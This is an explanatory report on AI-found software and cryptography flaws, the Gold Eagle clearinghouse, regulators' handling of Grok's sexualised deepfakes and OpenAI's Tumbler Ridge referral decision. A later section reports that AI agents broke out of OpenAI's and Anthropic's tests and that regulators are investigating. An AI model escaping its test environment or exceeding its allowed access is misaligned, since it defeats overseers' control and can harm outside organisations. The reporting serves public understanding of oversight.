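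People who find flaws usually report them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the maker privately and publish once a fix is ready or a deadline, commonly 45 or 90 days, has passed. The procedure developed when people found flaws a few at a time, but AI models can now find hundreds in a single product.

### From finder to user

Many reports go straight from the finder to the maker, as OpenAI's did. A coordinator helps when the finder doesn't know whom to tell, the maker doesn't answer, or several makers' products share the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) does this work in the United States. It publishes a guide to the procedure and maintains VINCE, a web platform where finders, makers and coordinators can discuss a case.

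The maker checks the report, works out which versions have the flaw and writes a fix. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the maker and the finder publish at the same time, so that users learn about the flaw and the fix together.

Users then have to install the fix. The hospital in the earlier example would get an update notice but never hear from the finder, and it would stay exposed until its staff acted on the notice. Attackers can read the notice too, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they can use AI to build a working exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. In March the security firm Mandiant said that fixes were coming out an average of seven days after exploits.

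### More reports than people can handle

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that the model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla fixed them all in the version it released on 21 April. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which normally discloses fewer than five flaws a month, disclosed 26 on one day in May.

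Both companies have professional security teams, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* reports that makers had fixed only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, about 6%. Katie Moussouris, who wrote the piece and co-wrote the international standards on handling reports of flaws, adds that Anthropic had not kept the dashboard up to date. The true figure may therefore have been higher.

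Suppose a maker can check and fix 40 reports a week but receives 100. After ten weeks it has 600 waiting, and a new report will wait 15 weeks, longer than a 90-day deadline. If half the reports are duplicates and somebody removes them first, the maker receives only 50 a week. After ten weeks the backlog is then 100 and the wait is two and a half weeks, but the backlog still grows by 10 reports a week until the maker can fix flaws faster.

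### How Gold Eagle works

The US government responded with the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which President Trump ordered in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline.

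The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, runs VINCE. The table compares the agencies' plan with the views of Moussouris and the other experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed in August.

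| Step | The agencies' plan | The experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating searches | Stop participants from scanning the same software twice | Researchers outside will go on scanning whatever they like |
| Intake | Accept large volumes of reports of flaws found with AI | Most finders will still go to the maker first |
| Validation | Check that each flaw is real | Less necessary than it was, because experienced users of the models now filter out most false reports |
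| Removal of duplicates | Merge reports of the same flaw | Valuable if done before reports reach the maker |
| Disclosure | Open a case in VINCE | CERT/CC has too few analysts |
| Priorities | Pick out the most dangerous flaws | Useful to makers, but each user's order will differ |
| Distribution | Get fixes and advice to everyone with the flaw | The most promising part |

Official descriptions differ on where reports are first submitted. At the launch, the National Cyber Director said they would go to the institute's platform. In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional channel that screens reports before they reach VINCE, where only those that meet the disclosure rules become cases, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA tells people with conventional reports to keep using VINCE. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains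 that finders may report to VINCE anonymously, or give their names if they want to join discussions with the maker.

Setting priorities is the hardest step to do centrally. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has called for "ruthless prioritization", according to Mondaq. But Moussouris points out that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive on prioritisation depend on the organisation applying them. For example, a flaw in infusion pump software is urgent for a hospital but irrelevant to a bank. Gold Eagle could tell both that attackers are already using a flaw, but each would still have to decide what to fix first.

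Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary and creates no duty to report, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Telling Gold Eagle about a flaw also doesn't count as reporting an incident, so any legal duty to report one still applies. Banks may come under some pressure to take part. Their supervisors may eventually want to see that they have at least considered Gold Eagle's information, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

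### The case for Gold Eagle and the doubts

The White House (2026) argues that Gold Eagle will cut duplicated scanning and give defenders fixes in order of urgency, faster than attackers can move. The government can add knowledge that private companies mostly lack about what hostile states and criminal groups are trying to break into. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that warning people about a flaw and telling them what to do is an important job for government. His support on this point is somewhat more credible because his firm runs Athena, one of several private projects that overlap with Gold Eagle.

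Alex Stamos, the security chief of another company in the field, saw no need for the government to step in. He would rather rebuild CISA, which had this role before the administration cut its staff and partnerships. Moussouris also objected to putting the Treasury in charge, because researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have none with the Treasury. The Treasury does have close contact with the large banks, which were among the first users of Mythos, but most of the software they depend on comes from companies it has never dealt with.

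CERT/CC's shortage of analysts is probably the more immediate problem. Moussouris thinks that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. A clearinghouse that delays reports would be worse than having no clearinghouse. An AI filter can shorten the queue, but somebody still has to persuade each maker to act.

A store of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target, because an intruder who got into VINCE could learn of flaws in many products without searching each one. This has happened on a smaller scale. The hacker who published details of the Sun Microsystems flaw had intercepted them from CERT. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks. Splitting the store between several private projects would limit the loss from any one theft but bring back the duplicates.

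The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports. A month later the agencies had published no results, and they do not seem to have published any since. Moussouris advised them to record how long makers took to fix flaws before the clearinghouse opened, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether it helped.

### Project Glasswing and the organisations outside it

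Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that selected companies could use Mythos to find flaws before attackers had similar tools. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations had access. Partners had signed a nondisclosure agreement that kept their findings inside the programme.

This restriction made sense at first, because details of a flaw in widely used software could be used to harm every other user, and they are more likely to leak before the maker has a fix if more people know them. But the agreement also prevented partners from telling people who could have reduced the danger. If JPMorganChase had found a flaw in a payment system it shared with hundreds of small banks, it could not have told those banks to restrict access to the system while they waited for a fix, or told a regulator that they were all exposed.

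Anthropic relaxed the terms in May, about six weeks after the launch. Partners may now share findings with regulators, other companies in their industry, open-source maintainers and the public, according to American Banker. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked for this in a letter published the same day, though Anthropic had already told its partners. He also asked OpenAI to make the same change to its trusted access programme. The new terms seem better, but now that partners may tell the public, it is more important that they still give the maker time to prepare a fix.

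The change allowed the large partners to warn smaller banks but did not require them to. It is not publicly known what, if anything, JPMorganChase passed on. The Star's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis, reports that staff were fixing scores of weaknesses in the systems of large and small banks. Reuters first reported this on 12 May, before news of the new terms, so the repairs can't be credited to those terms. Small banks also received the same public fixes as everyone else, such as the new version of Firefox.

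A public fix is enough to protect a bank that installs it quickly. But smaller banks did not get the earlier private warning or the chance to run Mythos on their own systems, where it might find flaws that no outside software maker would look for. Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to make it easier for community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities to get security tools, including advanced models "where appropriate". There is little public evidence of what they have received.

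### Three disclosures about cryptography

Cryptography is harder to repair than ordinary software because a mathematical weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses it, and fixing it may mean replacing the method everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI made three disclosures about such weaknesses in 2026, and press coverage often treated the second and third as one.

| | HAWK | Anthropic's lattice papers | The unpublished weaknesses |
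|---|---|---|---|
| Methods concerned | A candidate standard that nobody was using | Two new standards already coming into use | Some of the methods now protecting the internet |
| Practical danger | None | None at present | Not immediate, according to the companies and both governments |
| Who knew first | The designers, in June, and US government and industry partners | Several cryptographers, from 16 November, and the US government | The US government, on an undisclosed date |
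| Announced | 28 July | 30 November | 2 December by US agencies, 5 December by the companies |
| Published | Full method and working code | Four papers | No methods |

### HAWK

HAWK was a design for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods in use today. A researcher at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that outside experts had missed in two years of review. The symmetry let an attacker find the key with far less work.

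The expected work to attack the smallest version of HAWK fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimates for the larger versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, but those versions remained impractical to attack. The designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

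Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June. It published its findings on 28 July and also posted to the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Coordinated disclosure was easy in this case because Anthropic knew whom to tell and nobody was using HAWK, so the published code put no one at risk.

The attack was also easy to check because, as Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out, anyone could run the code against the weaker version and see whether it recovered the key. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can test this second attack by running it. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was right. If AI produces many results like this, designers could spend weeks on each report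 before they know whether they have a problem.

### The lattice papers and the rumours

The papers of 30 November concern ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards NIST published in 2024 to resist attacks by quantum computers. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that would solve some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

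Anthropic had shared the findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Some of them belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers that published its assessment on the day the papers came out. The group found that the attack would need far more computation than the best attacks already known, which are also impractical. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a group member who works at IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few.

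The group expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements could ever threaten the real standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, combine methods based on different mathematics, and design systems that can switch methods quickly. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the group asked NIST to standardise more varied methods, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

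The technical review went well, but the secrecy around it broke down in the last few days. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly keeping major discoveries in cryptography secret. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's new website, where the group promised a statement about a significant incident. He then said that the group was independent and that he had not meant to announce anything, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

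The same day, another person who had been told about the work, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title. Somebody had recovered the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Hashing protects a long random credential well, but people can guess the words of a title and hash each guess until one matches. Anyone who shares incident evidence as hashes runs the same risk if the evidence is easy to guess.

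The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had an advance copy and told the public before the release that the major cryptocurrencies were safe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me" and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers. Both are partly right, but Anthropic could have done more to limit the fear. It knew by 29 November that the attack had no practical use, and could have said so in one sentence without helping attackers.

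### The weaknesses announced in December

On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In a second statement, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Nine large technology companies backed the government's advice to move to the new standards. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

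In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes them as saying that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* notes that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

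The UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, confirmed part of this on 3 December. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He said 70% of British internet traffic already had the newer protection, and he thought the UK's timetable for moving the most important services to it by 2031 and the rest by 2035 was still sufficient. The NCSC nevertheless described the move as urgent in a statement that day.

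NIST also responded on 3 December. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that, after reviewing Anthropic's research, the agency remained confident in its new standards. It promised to retire the older methods sooner but gave no dates. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. An organisation looking for a deadline therefore has the date set by the companies, which know the details, and a much later one from the British government. There is no public explanation for the difference. The companies may find it easier to move than a hospital or a power station would.

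### How much to disclose before there is a fix

Whether to keep a flaw secret depends largely on how long it takes to fix. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding the flaw on their own. If the maker needs ten weeks to write a fix, the chance that attackers find the flaw first is about 18%. Publishing the details on the first day would almost certainly put them in attackers' hands, so it makes sense to wait. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, the risk over ten weeks rises to 65%, and makers have to work faster.

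If the repair takes five years, even a 2% weekly chance that someone else finds the flaw adds up to more than 99%. Silence then protects almost nobody for the whole period, so users need a warning long before the repair is finished. The December weaknesses are closer to this case. The real weekly chance is unknown, but two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they point out that American companies are not the only ones doing such work.

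A warning without details helps only if people can act on it. Organisations can move to new encryption standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. They also gain by starting early. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, and upgrading won't protect messages they have already copied. With an ordinary software flaw, users often need to know which product to switch off or restrict, but naming it may be enough to show attackers where to look. A private warning, like those Glasswing partners may now send, is usually better for such flaws.

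Even a vague warning lets attackers know that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Organisations' responses may also help attackers narrow their search. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. The move may have been a general precaution, but anyone looking for the weak method will have noticed it.

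Telling a government first carries its own risk. The NSA advises Americans on protecting their data but also spies on foreign communications, so it could exploit the weaknesses it learns about. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions, and the companies' statement suggests that they are continuing the research. Organisations outside the United States have to trust that what the NSA chose to make public matches the danger.

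The companies were right to withhold the methods, but keeping every date secret indefinitely is harder to justify. Without the dates, nobody outside can judge whether the companies reported promptly or how long the government waited before warning users. The companies could publish the dates once the most important systems have moved. Until then, an independent panel like the Cryptography Incident Review Group could examine the weaknesses confidentially and state publicly whether the official timetables are fast enough.

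## How sector regulators divide and join their work

One AI incident can break several laws, and most laws have their own regulator. After the hospital's agent e-mailed out patient records, a data protection authority would want to know why the agent could open them, and a health regulator would want to know whether patients were safe. If the two regulators don't talk to each other, the hospital answers many questions twice, and nobody examines anything outside both remits.

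The best-documented example concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Authorities in at least eleven countries and the European Commission responded.

### One chatbot, two companies and several laws

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to access Grok. X Corp. and xAI had the same parent company.

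| Service | Who runs it | Who sees an image it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, a chatbot inside the platform | X Corp. | The user, unless they share a link |
| @Grok, an account that replies in threads on X | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread |
| Grok's own app and website | xAI | The user, unless they share a link |

These differences determined what the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, could investigate. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's own app. It could investigate X, where the images spread, and it was considering a separate case about whether xAI kept children away from pornography.

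The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did not have this problem, because data protection law applies to the use of someone's photograph even if only one person sees the result. The ICO (2026) opened investigations into X and xAI on the same day as Ofcom's statement. Between them, the two regulators could examine how Grok made the images and how X spread them.

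Canada's privacy regulator reasoned similarly, holding that a fake image of an identifiable person is still that person's personal information. X and xAI argued that the users who typed the requests were responsible. The regulator disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, ran it and made money from it.

### Ways of dividing a case

Regulators can agree that one of them will lead. Under GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base runs the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and a board of all the EU's data protection authorities settles any dispute that remains. X has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) opened the inquiry into Grok's images on X. This spares X dozens of parallel cases, but every other country depends on how quickly the Irish authority works.

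Regulators can also sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on who handles what and which information they will exchange. It usually isn't legally binding. In a joint investigation, they pool staff and evidence. The Canadian and British privacy regulators did this after a data breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe, but they opened separate cases on Grok.

In the UK, Ofcom, the ICO and the competition and financial conduct regulators keep in touch between cases through a standing body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum has no powers of its own, and its members can share only the information their own laws allow.

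Article 66 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, sets binding rules for how the Commission and national regulators divide their work. When the Commission opens a case against a very large platform, it notifies the national regulators, who must send it whatever they know about the suspected breach and can no longer pursue that breach themselves. The Commission may then ask them for help, and they may use their own investigative powers to provide it.

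The Commission used this procedure for Grok. According to its announcement, reproduced by IT-Online, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, helped to prepare the case and would take part in it under Article 66(3). But Article 66 divides the work under only one law, so the Irish data protection inquiry into the same images runs separately under GDPR, with a different lead.

### What each authority did

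The table includes xAI's own changes to Grok, so that the order of events is clear.

| Date | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI | Adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's |
| 28 December | X and xAI | Begin investigating the sexualised images |
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers | Report the images to prosecutors and ask regulators to check X's compliance with the DSA |
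| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacts X |
| 6 January | Coimisiún na Meán | Says it is consulting the Commission |
| 8 January | xAI | Blocks such requests to @Grok and limits @Grok's image tool to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocks Grok until 1 February |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocks Grok until 23 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Announces an investigation into xAI, and later sends it a cease-and-desist letter |
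| 14 January | xAI | Extends its block to Grok on X and to Grok's own app |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy regulator | Opens cases against X and xAI |
| 16 January | Philippines | Blocks Grok until 21 January |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a DSA investigation into X |
| 3 February | ICO | Opens investigations into X and xAI |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Search X's offices |
| 17 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | Announces an inquiry into X |
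| 11 June | Canada's privacy regulator | Finds that both companies broke the law |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrows its case to illegal content |

Some of these actions were coordinated. Ofcom was in close contact with the ICO before the ICO opened its case, and the Commission worked with the Irish media regulator. Fakti.bg's *Grok under investigation for sexual deepfakes* reports that the French search involved Europol, the EU's police agency. All of these partners had legal or institutional ties before the incident. There is no comparable sign that Indonesia and Malaysia planned their blocks together, although the blocks came a day apart, or that California timed its announcement to match anyone else's.

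### What changed Grok, and how long it took

X and xAI introduced their first technical block 11 days after starting their own investigation, and extended it to every version of Grok after 17 days. The delay mattered because Grok was making so many images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day, including more than 23,000 of children over the whole period. Other estimates are lower. The Canadian regulator endorsed none of the estimates, but called the companies' response late and insufficient.

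xAI's first block came three days after Ofcom contacted X and before any country had blocked Grok or opened a formal investigation, so formal action can't explain it, though the threat of it might. By the time xAI extended the block on 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation and California was announcing one. Grok was also receiving terrible publicity, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to regulators.

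The changes did have an effect. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that more than half of the Grok images it sampled around the new year contained people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the proportion was close to 10%, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall. These figures don't measure how many images Grok made, and not every image of someone in a swimsuit is abusive.

X told the Canadian regulator in March that violations had fallen by about half, but its figure is less useful because it didn't give the starting number. xAI gave no figures showing whether its measures had worked on Grok's own app. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after the changes, even when users said the person had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

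The blocks in Asia are better evidence that pressure from a single country can work. Malaysia restored access after X announced further safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI committed to removing specific tools. However, both countries were negotiating after xAI's main changes of 14 January, so the companies may have promised work that was already under way.

### Was it a failure of coordination?

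Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls the response to Grok "a textbook case of fragmented response". It argues that nobody effectively stopped Grok's images, and that nobody could have without coordination between countries.

The first part is a fair description. Each authority acted under its own law and on its own timetable, and Grok's rules still differ by country. In October, Ofcom reported that xAI had stopped people in the UK from using Grok's own app to view, make or share pornography. This fits Just Security's complaint that xAI does the minimum each country requires. Yet in its account of the January changes, the Canadian regulator described blocks for all users, paying or not, and mentioned no national limits.

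The second part is too strong. The share of revealing images fell sharply within two weeks of the uncoordinated pressure. Just Security also overlooks an advantage of acting separately, which let each authority move without waiting for the others. Indonesia blocked Grok 16 days before the Commission opened its case, and would probably have acted later if the two had first needed to agree on a joint response.

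Just Security proposes that AI safety institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours, and that governments sign agreements requiring them to respond when another country notifies them of a harm. Exchanging data would have added little in this case, because the images appeared in public threads and the press was covering them. A duty to respond might have helped more, although under the proposal each country would act only within its own legal powers.

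The regulators lacked reliable evidence of whether the safeguards worked. The ICO, the Canadian and Irish data protection authorities and the Commission could have sent the companies one set of test requests and asked for the results in a single format. This would have meant less work for the companies and prevented them from giving one regulator a percentage and another a general assurance.

The authorities could also have learned from each other how the companies had assessed the risk beforehand. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU did not assess Grok, and that X rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The Canadian regulator found that xAI's privacy assessment also treated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk. The assessment did not cover @Grok separately,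 because the account used the same data as the other services. That reasoning overlooked the fact that @Grok posted its images in public.

### Why the formal cases are slower

By early December 2026, the European Commission and Ofcom had each spent more than ten months on their cases without a decision. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out a broad inquiry covering illegal content, gender-based violence, harm to users' health, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok to the platform.

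An open investigation can lead a company to improve its product before the regulator makes a ruling. Ofcom must give X a provisional decision and time to reply before it can reach a final one. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator narrowed its case in October partly to make faster progress. Its investigators had found that users of some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding.

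Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom describes blocking as a major step that it is unlikely to take routinely, because of the effect on free expression.

Canada's privacy regulator finished first, in just under five months. It had combined its cases against the two companies in one report to save time. But it cannot issue orders or fines (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). It recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok's image tool until they could show the safeguards worked. They refused, but promised quarterly reports and independent audits.

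Political pressure may also slow the European cases. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches of the DSA, after a two-year investigation. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge to the fine, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission maintains that this changes nothing. But the US government may also contest any decision on Grok, which gives the Commission a reason to prepare that case more carefully, and so more slowly.

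An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in early December. Vergnolle draws a different lesson from the delay, questioning whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the old ones. She is right that sexualised images of children were already illegal. But Ofcom's difficulty with Grok's own app shows that existing laws can also have gaps, so faster enforcement would not have been enough everywhere.

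### Finance and the Mythos model

Financial supervisors started with closer ties than the regulators in the Grok case. They deal with the same banks every day and have standing groups for emergencies. In the United States, a committee under the Treasury brings together federal and state financial regulators to address threats to the sector's infrastructure. In the UK, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have a joint framework for responding to major disruptions, and the cyber and crime agencies are also involved in it.

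Such groups can arrange a meeting quickly, but their members can discuss only what they know. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model gave them a new kind of problem. Supervisors had no known attack on a bank to investigate. The most useful evidence was what the model had found, but Project Glasswing's nondisclosure terms at first stopped JPMorganChase from sharing its findings with supervisors or the rest of the sector.

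Bank supervisors have wide powers to inspect the banks they oversee, so a supervisor that knew what to ask for might have obtained JPMorganChase's findings about its own systems despite the contract. Those powers would not have covered flaws that other partners had found in software the banks also use. To learn of those flaws, supervisors depended on Anthropic, which is not a bank. In the EU, DORA lets financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers, but only those they have designated as critical to the sector.

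Anthropic removed the obstacle in May by changing its terms, which the existing crisis groups could not have done themselves. Those groups could then distribute whatever partners chose to pass on. Supervisors could prevent a repeat by asking developers to agree, before releasing such a model to selected banks, that those banks may always inform their supervisors.

### The Commission and the escaped agents

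On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them, before going public, that agents had broken out of the companies' tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, so they already had a working contact at the AI Office.

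Two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. No other EU authority shares this job, so it does not have to settle who leads. It can now:

- demand documents and information, and fine a company that supplies incorrect answers
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
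- fine a company of this size up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

On 9 October, more than two months after these powers took effect, the Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, on the panel's advice, the office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. By then OpenAI had published its technical report, and Anthropic had revised its account of its own incidents.

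On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, but there may be two ways around this. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

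The official's argument is easier to defend because it depends on an event outside the laboratory. It requires proof of an effect in the EU, which may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected European organisations. The argument that the companies failed to assess risks would cover more cases, including an agent that takes over a developer's own server and goes no further. But it applies the law to the research itself, which the exemption seems to rule out. Under either argument, the Commission would have to show that it can penalise conduct in July, when the duties applied but its power to fine did not. It would have a stronger case over anything the companies failed to do after 2 August.

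Like the Commission, the ICO has been making enquiries. In October it confirmed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute how they test and use agents. It is concerned with personal data, which agents may expose when they enter somebody else's systems. The enquiry to the institute is notable because the institute's own tests went wrong in July and the ICO has legal powers. But the ICO is unlikely to examine decisions that did not involve personal data.

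### Relationships, powers and access

A good relationship with a developer gets a regulator information sooner, but it does not guarantee a quick decision. The Commission heard about the escaped agents before the public did, yet took more than four months to get as far as planning formal proceedings. Opening a formal case can also damage the relationship. The ICO was working informally with 11 large AI developers, and ten of them made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The ICO paused this work with xAI once it opened the Grok investigation, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

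Clear powers help most when the demand is narrow. In November 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. The Irish regulator clearly had authority over X's use of personal data, and X could comply by ending one use of it. Canada's regulator made a much broader request, that a popular product be suspended, and had no way to enforce it.

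A regulator's access to an AI product depends heavily on whether the product is public. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned to test Grok on X in February and March with its own accounts and devices, for which it needed no help from X. To test an unreleased model, such as OpenAI's research model, a regulator needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal right to examine it. The Commission has had that right only since August.

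The Grok case also suggests that the power to stop a feature temporarily may be more useful than a large fine, because Grok was generating hundreds of thousands of images a day, while the investigations into X will take a year or more. The DSA allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases. Such an order can be short if the company knows what it must do to have it lifted. The Philippines lifted its block on Grok after five days.

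## What police need and what they can do

Regulators deal with companies, so if the danger comes from a person, such as a user planning an attack, somebody has to involve the police. Police cannot see what people type into a chatbot, so a case often starts with a company deciding whether to call them.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to DW. Reports soon followed that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the killings without telling the police.

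In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president for global policy confirmed that an automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated the decision. Canada's national police force, the RCMP, confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the shooting, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

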